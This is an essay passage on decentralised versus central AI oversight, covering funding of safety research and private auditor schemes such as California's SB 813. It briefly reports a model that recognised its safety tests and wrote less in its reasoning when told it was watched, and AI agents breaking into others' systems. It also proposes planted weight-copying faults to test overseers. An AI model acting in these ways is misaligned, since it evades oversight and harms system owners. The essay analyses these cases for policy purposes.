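Irreversible harms are the hardest case. Suppose, using invented figures, that experiments with new training methods are independent and that each has a 20% chance of finding a better method and a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster.

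| Number of experiments | Chance that at least one finds a better method | Chance that at least one causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |

Other developers can copy a single success, so the benefit of further experiments soon levels off, while the chance of disaster keeps growing almost in proportion to their number. The second ten experiments add about ten percentage points to the chance of success and nearly nine to the chance of disaster. If the worst outcome were the bankruptcy of one developer, an 18% chance of it would be worth accepting for a better method. Even a much worse outcome would hardly affect the decision if its chance were one in a million per experiment. So a decentralist who wants more experiments needs some estimate of how likely and how severe a disaster would be, which can't be derived from ignorance of the future.

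Small failures might give people that estimate before a large one happens. Cowen relies on this when he says that puts would pay out before everyone died. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was such a failure, since the company survived and other developers then searched their own records.

But developers must also be able to see that something is wrong. Rodriguez (2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's Astra model in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The model could tell that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour might not have continued outside the tests. When the testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

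If twenty developers relied on the same test and their models could recognize it, they would learn no more than one developer would. Twenty different tests would be more likely to expose the problem. So where a failure could be irreversible, having many people check each model is safer than having many people release models.

### Mistakes made everywhere at once

A central body can make irreversible mistakes too. Suppose an agency requires every developer to use one approved safety test, and models learn to recognize it. Every developer would then release its model with the agency's approval, and nobody would have a conflicting result from another test. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to put a common limit on the most dangerous experiments, but also a reason not to make everyone check safety the same way.

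An agency can also be too cautious. If it wrongly bans a training method, every developer has to stop using it, and no rival can show that the ban was unnecessary. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about over-regulating AI. She considers the stakes tiny compared with those of under-regulating it, and compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She also doubts that a halt would last an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable.

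Historical cases lend some support to both sides. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on the Asilomar precautions in 1976, and relaxed most of them over the following decade as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents. The American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land, which took effect in 1973, was still in force fifty years later. Biologists could continue most of their work in contained laboratories, where they gathered evidence that the rules were too strict, but aircraft makers had little reason to develop a quieter supersonic airliner they couldn't sell for flights across America.

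A central precaution is therefore easier to correct if it lets people keep producing evidence about whether it is needed. A 60-day wait before each new model is released does this, because developers can study the model in the meantime. So does a ban that expires unless legislators renew it. A government that is unsure whether to act can also build the capacity to act later.

Grace is right that people can usually end a mistaken delay but cannot reverse extinction. However, some harms of delay are also permanent. If AI would have helped find a cure a year earlier, ending the delay does not help the patients who died that year. A worldwide halt would also require inspectors with the power to stop any developer, and the governments that controlled them might be reluctant to give up that power once the danger had passed.

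## Choosing and funding safety research without prices

Developers can check their models in different ways only if researchers have devised different tests, and someone has to pay them to do that. Much safety research is a public good without customers, so funders can't judge from sales whether it was worth its cost. Foundations pay for much of the research done outside AI companies, and a small number of people decide which proposals get the money. We can't use Hayek's argument from prices to judge whether this arrangement is good, because the research would have no price even if there were many more foundations.

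### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Scientists may be able to coordinate without prices or a planner. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962), the chemist and philosopher who coined the term "tacit knowledge", argues that researchers who each choose their own problems are cooperating closely. He points out that women shelling peas together would shell just as many if each worked alone, but scientists cut off from one another would use up the problems they already had, and progress would stop. Something must therefore be coordinating them.

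He illustrates this with a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish quickly. If the organizer divides the pieces equally and the helpers work separately, few of anyone's pieces fit together. Giving each helper a complete copy of the puzzle is hardly better, because the team will do little more than its best member could do alone. The helpers go much faster if they work on one puzzle in sight of each other. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for a piece that can now be added. A supervisor who directed every move would slow them to the speed of one person, since nobody else would be looking for the next piece.

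Scientists adjust their work to one another's published results, much as people solving a jigsaw puzzle together respond to the pieces already on the table. Polanyi regards the market as a special case of this mutual adjustment, in which canneries respond to prices. Prices also motivate people, as professional standards do in science. Scientists want their colleagues to find their work plausible, valuable and original. The first two standards encourage conformity, while the third rewards dissent. No one can judge all of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to her own, and these areas overlap enough to connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine.

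Polanyi's main evidence is a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial, and the universities almost completely ignored the exercise. He concludes that a central authority can't improve on the usual practice of appointing the most distinguished people, whatever their subject. But the Royal Society had no power to enforce its lists, so the episode is weak evidence about a planner with money. The Manhattan Project had such power and had just succeeded, although Polanyi makes an exception for emergencies.

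He also gives critics of big foundations less support than they might expect, because he thinks it doesn't matter whether research money comes from a few sources or many, as long as the funders follow scientific opinion. On this view, a single foundation could pay for all AI safety research without doing harm if it let researchers judge each other's work.

### Where the puzzle is out of sight

Polanyi says he has "merely set aside" research in industrial and government laboratories, where a lot of AI safety research happens. If a developer discovers that a promising safeguard fails on its newest model and keeps the result secret, researchers elsewhere may spend a year on the same safeguard. Secrecy also changes what motivates the company's own researchers. Outsiders can't admire work they never see, so managers' opinions of it matter more.

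Secrecy is sometimes justified. A paper explaining which dangerous requests a filter fails to catch would help other developers repair their filters, but also help people who want to make weapons. Researchers could instead share it with a few trusted colleagues, but then only those colleagues could build on it.

Polanyi also thought it nonsensical to steer science toward social benefits, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme for a technical use of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. Seven months later the United States dropped the atomic bomb. The difficulty of foreseeing benefits is a good reason to let some researchers follow their curiosity. But people fund AI safety research to prevent harm, possibly within a few years, and the work that interests scientists may not do that. A surprising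 discovery about a small model might impress them more than a dull check of whether an old safeguard still works on a new one. Someone then has to fund the check, which is roughly the job Darwin wanted the Royal Society to do.

Polanyi's account fits safety research best when the results are public and others can study the models. Otherwise, premise 4 of the Hayekian argument, that separate actors coordinate well enough without a centre, needs more support than Polanyi gives it.

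### Funders and Soviet price-setters

In 2022 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited money, applied the planning debate to grants. The essay, *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, objects that about a dozen people were giving away hundreds of millions of dollars, and compares them to the Soviet officials who struggled to set correct prices. Since grantmakers can't know every applicant, they rely on shortcuts, such as whether someone they know can vouch for the applicant, whether her background is impressive and whether she shares their view of what would help. Each shortcut is reasonable, but if every grantmaker uses the same ones, a talented applicant whom none of them knows has no other funder to try.

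The Soviet comparison is loose because Soviet planners had to set a vast number of interdependent prices, while a foundation chooses among perhaps a few hundred proposals. Removing Soviet planners also allowed market prices to form, but adding foundations does not create a price for safety research. The essay's better argument is about mistakes, which it illustrates with virus scanners. Two scanners that each catch 90% of viruses are no better than one if they catch the same 90%, but together they catch 99% if their failures are unrelated.

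The same arithmetic applies to two funders who each miss 10% of good projects. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Suppose two funders each miss 10% of the projects worth funding. They jointly miss 1% if their mistakes are independent and 10% if they have identical blind spots. In general, the share they both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the second funder knows the same people and went to the same universities as the first, and this makes the correlation one half, they jointly miss 5.5%. The second funder then catches fewer than half of the projects that the first one missed.

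The first commenter replied with the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose that each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a given harmful project. The chance that at least one of ten independent funders backs it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

| Independent funders | Good projects that all of them miss | Chance that a given harmful project gets money |
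|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 | almost none | 40% |

Whether another funder is worth adding depends on how much damage the harmful projects do. Suppose funders receive proposals for 50 good projects and two harmful ones. A second funder adds an average of 4.5 good projects and about 0.1 harmful ones, which is worthwhile unless a harmful project does more than about 47 times as much damage as a good one does good. A third adds less than half a good project and nearly as much harm as the second, so the break-even ratio falls to about five. In this example, most of the benefit of decentralizing comes from the second independent funder.

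Funders could also agree to require more than one approval. If a project needed support from three of ten funders, a harmful one would get through about 1% of the time, and a good one would almost never be rejected. Both error rates are lower than a single funder's, but only if all ten can judge every proposal equally well. The Hayekian case for more funders rests on projects that only one of them understands, and a three-vote rule would reject those. It makes more sense to require extra approvals only for proposals that could do serious harm, such as a study of how engineered pathogens evade detection. The essay's author reached a similar position in the comments, conceding that the curse is a great argument for central funding in many areas and proposing to try other methods outside the hazardous ones.

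### Who pays for safety research in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main charitable funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
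| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Fund that pools money from more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organizer of grants, chiefly for the investor Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | | 32 | 138 |

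Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. These shares are rough. Coefficient Giving's figures include money for other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, and counting only its AI fund lowers its 2025 share to about 67%. Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The table also leaves out what governments and most AI companies spend on safety research.

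The new money may bring less independence than the falling share suggests. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who judged proposals for that fund in 2025, are also judges for Lightcone Commons, one of the new funders. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so a researcher who wants to expose a flaw in OpenAI's models might prefer to seek funding elsewhere. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety.

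Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, suggests judging the concentration of funding by whether anyone could replace the main funder if it withdrew (*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, 2026). He thinks nobody could replace Coefficient Giving for many of its grantees, and he compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. In Polanyi's republic of science, researchers worry instead about the opinion of their peers, which many people form together.

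Depending on one funder is also risky when the funder is generous and well run. The 2022 essay praised the FTX Future Fund for letting outsiders make grants, but later that year the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed and the money disappeared. Lewars would rather have a second funder of Coefficient Giving's size than see the existing one double. He discloses a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory business and a small fund.

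### Regranting

Regranting lets a large donor use other people's local knowledge while the money still comes from one source. The donor divides a budget among people who know different parts of the field, and each of them makes grants without asking a committee. On Manifund, an applicant posts a proposal in public, and a regrantor who knows the work can decide alone to fund it. The whole process can be finished in days. The platform moved about $7 million to 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar with about 40 "Speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants.

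Lightcone Commons gives its regrantors something like a profit motive. A regrantor can pay a project immediately, and if the judges in the next funding round also allocate money to that project, the first of it refills the regrantor's budget. Regrantors whose choices the judges endorse can therefore keep making grants. But unlike a cannery's profit, which depends on what customers buy, a regrantor's budget depends on what other experts think before anyone knows whether the project worked. Regrantors may learn to pick projects that the judges already like, which would defeat the purpose.

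### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main method, the S-Process, lets several judges compare notes without having to agree. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the steps:

1. Each judge, or "Recommender", states how valuable it would be to give each applicant a first sum of money, then a further sum, and so on.
2. A program lets the judges take turns, and on each turn it allocates money to whatever that judge values most at the margin.
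3. The judges vote on which applications to discuss, talk about them and revise their numbers.
4. The donor states how much he values deferring to each judge, which affects how much money each one directs.
5. The donor can adjust the final grants.

Suppose three judges rate one project 9, 0 and 0 and another 4, 4 and 4. A committee that went by the average would choose the second project, which averages 4 to the first's 3. In the S-Process, the first judge can use her turn to fund the project she rates 9, even though the other two think it is worthless. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one judge is excited about. This makes good use of knowledge that only one judge has, but it also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse.

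The judges disagree a great deal. Since 2024 the fund has had two extra panels, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes as focusing on freedom and fairness. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the main panel recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, while the freedom panel recommended $1,561,000 and the fairness panel nothing. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, the main panel recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom panel $77,000. If the main panel or the freedom panel had decided alone, one of these groups would have received very little, although each panel might have given more to a group that the other had not funded.

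The fund also helps other donors adjust to its decisions, much as Polanyi's scientists adjust to published results. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended more funding than the fund could provide. In 2023 the fund itself adjusted to the decisions of Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme with many of the same applicants, so that nobody would accidentally get too much money.

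There is little evidence about how good the resulting grants are. A former judge writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process is slow and unpleasant for judges and applicants. The judge calls the decisions "moderately good" and guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. This is one insider's impression, and nobody can check it by observing which disasters the grants prevented. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs the process admitted that the 2026 round had caused confusion and delays. That year the company invited nine outside organizations to give opinions on 30 to 35 grants that might do harm. The organizations had no veto, so a determined judge could still get a grant funded over their objections.

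### Quadratic funding

Regranting and the S-Process both rely on people whom a donor has chosen. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, relies on anyone willing to give a little of their own money. A large donor provides a matching fund, members of the public contribute to the projects they like, and the matching fund tops up each project until its total is

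(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and no match. If a hundred people give $1 each, it gets 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the matching fund. In practice the fund is limited, so organizers scale the matches down.

The formula uses square roots because people tend to give too little to a public good. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations. One more dollar from donor i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars. She stops giving when that increase is worth one dollar to her, so she values the project's last dollar at √cᵢ/S dollars. These values sum to 1 across all donors. The project therefore stops growing where it should, when its last dollar is worth one dollar to all the donors together.

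Quadratic funding works if people know what a project is worth to them. Residents can judge a park, but few people can judge a method for detecting deception in a neural network. If only three specialists understand the method and each gives $100, it gets (3 × 10)² = $900, less than a tenth of what a hundred casual supporters can direct with $1 each. One person with a hundred fake accounts could direct just as much. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* proposed having a central team screen out harmful projects first, which would help with the unilateralist's curse but not with the public's lack of knowledge. Another commenter cited Gitcoin, a platform that has distributed large sums to open-source software in this way. Programmers use that software every day and can tell whether it works, whereas users of an AI model can't tell from experience which research made it safer.

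### The case for a few experts

Commenters on the 2022 essay also defended having a few expert funders. One pointed out that a funder who sees many proposals can compare them. Suppose 100 proposals arrive and there is money for ten. A single funder with perfect judgment would choose the ten best. If ten equally good funders each saw a different ten proposals and chose one, they would fund only six or seven of the best ten on average, because some funders would see several of the best but could choose only one. But funders can avoid this by sharing applications. Lightcone Commons already imports proposals submitted to Manifund and other funders.

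Confidential information is harder to share. Another commenter compared grants to hiring, where an employer learns more from a candid reference than from a written profile. A former colleague may tell one trusted grantmaker that an applicant mistreats staff or exaggerates results, but is unlikely to tell a hundred regrantors or post it publicly. This is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and here a small group of grantmakers is more likely to hear it. But that group will hear little about applicants nobody in its network has met, so it needs other funders to find them.

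The same commenter argued that grantmakers also build new fields, which is probably the strongest argument for large funders. A funder that waits for applications won't hear from organizations that nobody has thought of founding. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, and in September 2026 it published a list of AI safety organizations it would like someone to start, offering between $200,000 and more than $200 million. A Speculator with $500,000 could not make such an offer. Polanyi's rule of following the most distinguished scientists doesn't help when a field has no distinguished scientists yet. Building a field requires a large budget and patience, but two large funders could each have both.

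The commenter also compared the best experts to chess grandmasters, whose reasons a weaker player can't follow even when they explain every move. Someone else objected that chess players become experts because they soon find out whether they have won. People who fund research to prevent a catastrophe ten years away don't get that feedback. When there are several funders, a funder can sometimes see how a project it rejected turned out, if another funder supported it. Groves would not have learned that thermal diffusion was useful if the Navy had not paid for it.

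Lewars accepts that more funders could mean more harmful grants, but he expects fewer than fifteen large ones and thinks they would be safer than hundreds. By the arithmetic above, at least one of fifteen independent funders would still back a given harmful project 54% of the time. He replies that a handful of funders who compare notes are hardly independent. He is right, but funders who compare notes on everything will also come to share blind spots, and the chance of missing a good project will rise from 1% back toward 10%.

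Funders could compare only their judgments about harm. One commenter on the 2022 essay suggested that they agree not to support projects most of them consider harmful, but that each stay free to back projects only it finds promising. A funder worried about a proposed experiment with pathogens would warn the others, but one who just thought a technique was a dead end would turn it down and let the others decide for themselves.

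## Shared rules with competing overseers

Funders who agree to refuse harmful projects but otherwise choose for themselves combine a shared rule with separate decisions. Several proposals for overseeing AI developers are similar. Government would decide a few things for everyone, and private bodies that know more about AI would decide the rest.

### Rules and orders

These proposals rely on a distinction between general rules and orders that Hayek worked out in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973. A general rule applies to everyone, including people the lawmaker has never heard of, and mostly sets out what they may not do. An order requires particular people to do something because the person in charge wants a particular result. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek had earlier compared this to the difference between telling drivers where to go and giving them a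 highway code, whose writers don't need to know where anyone is going.

A law that requires every developer to report break-ins by its agents is a rule in this sense. An official who tells one company to move forty engineers to research on deceptive models is giving an order, and she needs to know what the engineers would otherwise be doing to give it sensibly. A lawmaker needs less knowledge to write a rule, but the rule can still be bad. For example, a ban on training any model above a certain size applies to everyone equally, but the limit could be in the wrong place.

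In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball uses Hayek's terms to say that he wants AI governance to be "nomocratic", or built around a process, rather than "teleocratic", or built around a goal. He compares the task to writing a constitution, which lays down how people will settle disputes without setting them a common goal.

### Ball's licensed overseers

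Ball's scheme has six main steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private overseers. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. Each overseer publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants to take part chooses an overseer, which certifies the company if it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
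4. A certified developer gains protection from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the overseer withdraws its certificate for breaking the standards.
6. The commission audits the overseers from time to time and decides whether to renew their licences. It can revoke the licence of a negligent one, such as an overseer that ignores violations.

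If someone used a certified developer's model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. Ball points out that nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudulent call. He also imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the spring's owner should be liable for everything the apes then do with that intelligence.

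But a phone company can't easily tell which calls are fraudulent. AI developers can monitor requests and train their models to refuse some of them, and Ball lists such monitoring among his own safeguards. Liability gives developers a reason to use what they know about misuse. Under Ball's scheme, the overseer's audit would have to give them that reason, so their incentive would depend largely on how strict the overseer is.

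The protection covers only misuse by others. It would not have covered OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage with no customer involved. The overseers might have helped, though, because Ball wants them to examine whole companies, including their internal use of models. He thinks any legal definition of a dangerous model soon goes out of date, whereas a company is easy to identify.

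Ball wants several overseers to compete because he doesn't claim to know which standards or inspection methods are best. He is applying Hayek's claim that competition discovers knowledge to regulation itself. One overseer might specialize in models that anyone can download, and another might build AI systems that monitor a developer continuously. Developers could also opt out and accept ordinary liability, so the scheme would compete with tort law. However, their choices would show which arrangement suits developers and give little evidence about which one better protects the people their models might harm.

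### Regulatory markets and overlapping centres

Ball took much of his inspiration from a proposal that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark first circulated in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislators can't translate what they want into technical requirements quickly enough, but that if they leave the job to industry, companies make choices about values that voters should control.

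Under their plan, government sets the outcome it wants and makes companies buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. For example, it might limit how many fraudulent payments a bank's AI system may approve. A private regulator could then write software that samples the bank's transactions. Officials would judge the regulator by whether its client banks stayed within the limit, and would not need to understand the software. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy such services.

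This is a mixture by Hayek's distinction. The limit on fraud specifies a result, but it applies to every bank and leaves the method open. Ball's scheme is closer to a pure process, so it largely leaves overseers to decide how safe a model must be. He accepts that lawmakers could add numerical targets later, once they have enough data on incidents.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, would do without a licensing body. He argues for many overlapping centres of governance, such as courts, existing agencies, industry groups and professional bodies. Government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. This is close to Dickinson's reliance on general law, but gives voluntary standards a larger role. Overlap helps because a court may catch a fault that an industry group missed. But none of these bodies is required to look for faults, and developers can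 ignore voluntary standards.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reply to Thierer by comparing AI to nuclear technology. They sympathize with the complaint that governments overregulated nuclear power plants, but point out that almost nobody would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. They suspect that people who would leave AI to the market don't really expect it to become that powerful. The comparison assumes a good deal about AI, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether mistakes would be survivable. Thierer's approach depends on their being survivable, which is premise 5 of the Hayekian argument.

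| Proposal | Who sets the goal | Who holds the knowledge | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | The legislature asks for a high standard of care, and each overseer defines it | Developers and overseers | Developers, who can lose their protection, and overseers, who can lose their licences |
| Hadfield and Clark | Government, by setting outcomes | Private regulators and the companies they oversee | Companies that break their regulator's requirements, and regulators whose clients miss the targets |
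| Thierer | No single body | Companies, courts, agencies and professional bodies, each in part | Anyone who breaks existing law |

### Would overseers compete by being lenient?

Competition among overseers could reward the ones that demand the least. A shopper whose food spoils in a badly sealed jar tries another brand, but a developer that hires a lax overseer saves money while other people bear most of the risk. A similar problem arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

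Ball's main safeguard is that all of an overseer's clients lose their protection if the commission revokes its licence, which it can do when the overseer's carelessness leads to one client causing a major harm. Ball expects this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient overseer.

An example with invented figures shows how far this works. Suppose each client of a lax overseer has an independent 2% chance each year of causing a harm that costs the overseer its licence, and that losing protection costs a developer $2 billion. With one client and with five, a developer's expected yearly loss is

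0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million

(1 − 0.98⁵) × $2 billion ≈ $192 million.

If a lax audit saves $100 million a year, a developer will avoid a lax overseer that four others have joined but will still gain by hiring one with no other clients. Ball's safeguard only discourages developers from gathering under the same lax overseer, so the commission would also have to watch for small overseers that depend on one company.

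An overseer with many clients poses the opposite problem, since the government may not dare to close it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over its work for Enron, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. Its clients had to find new auditors, and only four large accounting firms remained. When one of these, KPMG, reached a settlement over tax shelters in 2005, many observers thought prosecutors were reluctant to leave only three. A commission might likewise hesitate to revoke one overseer's licence if doing so would expose most of the AI industry to lawsuits.

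Hadfield and Clark rely more on measurement. If the banks under one regulator approve twice as many fraudulent payments as those under another, officials will see it within months, and the first regulator will lose its licence for being lenient. Measurement doesn't work for catastrophes, because an overseer, like an insurer, may well go a decade without one whether its clients are careful or not.

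A commission could get quicker evidence by giving each overseer a model with a hidden fault, such as a tendency to copy its own weights when it detects no monitoring, and seeing which overseers find it. A failed test would give officials a reason to revoke a licence before anyone came to harm. Real faults may not resemble the planted ones, but an overseer that kept missing the planted ones would be hard to defend. The commission would need some skilled staff to prepare the models, though far fewer than it would need to inspect every developer itself.

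Overseers also need to be independent, which is harder when they rely on a developer's help. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read the agents' records with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. They may have had no better way to read so much material. But an overseer that needs this kind of help may hesitate to offend the company that provides it, and a model may miss the same things as other models in its family.

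Ball suggests making overseers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry, though he accepts that some will have to because much of the expertise is there. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed another remedy, which is for government or a common pool to pay the evaluators so that none of them depends on a particular developer for income (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

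### What California kept

California's SB 813 began much closer to Ball's design than it ended. Fathom sponsored the bill, and Ball held a fellowship there when he wrote his paper. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the 2025 draft would have had the state's attorney general appoint private regulatory bodies for renewable three-year terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models in civil suits.

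By June 2026 the bill had gained a central commission of seven people, which would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and all the other places where people use AI. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists. This is Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, though the Chamber also represents companies that prefer looser standards.

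Legislators then removed the commission, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. The agency must also determine when to suspend an organization, considering factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor security. Before settling the criteria, it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies.

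Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, and hiring one doesn't give them immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

So California has kept Ball's competing overseers but removed the main incentive he gave developers to use them. A developer might still pay for an assessment to impress customers or a future jury. The change preserves victims' right to sue even if the overseer was lenient, but it also lets a developer with something to hide avoid hiring one.

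An approved organization may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on what it finds. This rules out the crudest kind of bribery. But the organization will know that the developer can still hire a more lenient one next year.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without joining a public register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and an earlier draft would have banned such a move for a year afterwards. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. However, the law doesn't create more work for good auditors.

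### Duties to hire auditors and to report

Illinois legislators did create such work in May 2026, when they passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker indicated he would sign. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covers developers of large models with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company is complying. The auditor can see whatever material the audit reasonably requires. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

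Illinois leaves developers to write their own plans, which makes good use of local knowledge but lets a company with undemanding plans pass its audit easily. A federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 tries to fix this. A national centre would license auditors, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The auditor would also judge whether the developer's plan was adequate. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market, except that the draft sets no measurable outcome that officials could use to compare auditors.

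MLex (2026) reported on 10 September that federal legislation was still stalled, and predicted that other states would copy California's new laws in 2027. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Because the accord is voluntary, no agency can punish a signatory that picks a lenient auditor or stops paying a strict one. The accord's value depends largely on whether the auditors publish enough for outsiders to judge their work.

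The European Union focuses on getting information to a central office. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand documents and further information from these developers, and can fine those that refuse. Winter and Bullock explain that under the accompanying code of practice, developers prepare a general safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and in some cases send these to the European AI Office.

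These duties fit Hayek's idea of a general rule fairly well, since they apply to every developer of such models and don't prescribe particular safeguards. But like other disclosure duties, they can't make a company reveal what it hasn't found out.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to learn about AI before telling developers how to build it. They think that AI might transform society within ten years, but that nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would help. They also think a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Since it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways of testing models, they want governments to start now.

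Winter and Bullock argue that rules written too early often fail to cover what they were meant to regulate. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the world's best models, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the rules cover, because it can change a definition faster than a legislature can.

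Winter and Bullock would start with reporting. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned, about five companies would have sent the government test results and security information every few months. Winter and Bullock estimate that each report would take one email. They would then add independent audits, more government testing, and legal protection for employees who report serious dangers.

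Whistleblower protection matters a great deal if knowledge is scattered, because it lets an official hear from an engineer whose managers don't understand what she has seen, or don't want to. California protects employees who report that their company has broken a law. It also protects some who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or deal with such risks. An engineer with other duties who notices a danger that breaks no law may have no protection.

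Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation. They argue that, given the stakes, a measure with a 5% chance of helping would be worth many times its cost. That may justify a large budget, but if almost any measure would pass this test, it doesn't help an agency decide whether to hire more testers or build a secure office for whistleblowers first. People who distrust officials will add that an agency with a large staff tends to expand what it does. Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's powers and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House.

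It is harder to know when to stop preparing and adopt binding rules. They accept that such rules could become necessary if dire risks to public safety appear, but they published their essay in April 2026, before AI agents from several companies were known to have broken into other people's systems. Those incidents could be read as a sign that such risks have appeared, though someone could reply that the damage was small and that officials still have too much to learn.

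One of their own suggestions would help settle this. A legislature can pass a rule that takes effect only if something specific happens. For example, if two independent testers found that a model could break into a well-defended company without human help, the rule could require the developer to keep it off the market until both had checked its safeguards. Legislators wouldn't have to predict when such a model would arrive or how it would work, but they would have to make sure that the testers saw it before customers did and that the developer couldn't replace a tester whose answer it disliked.
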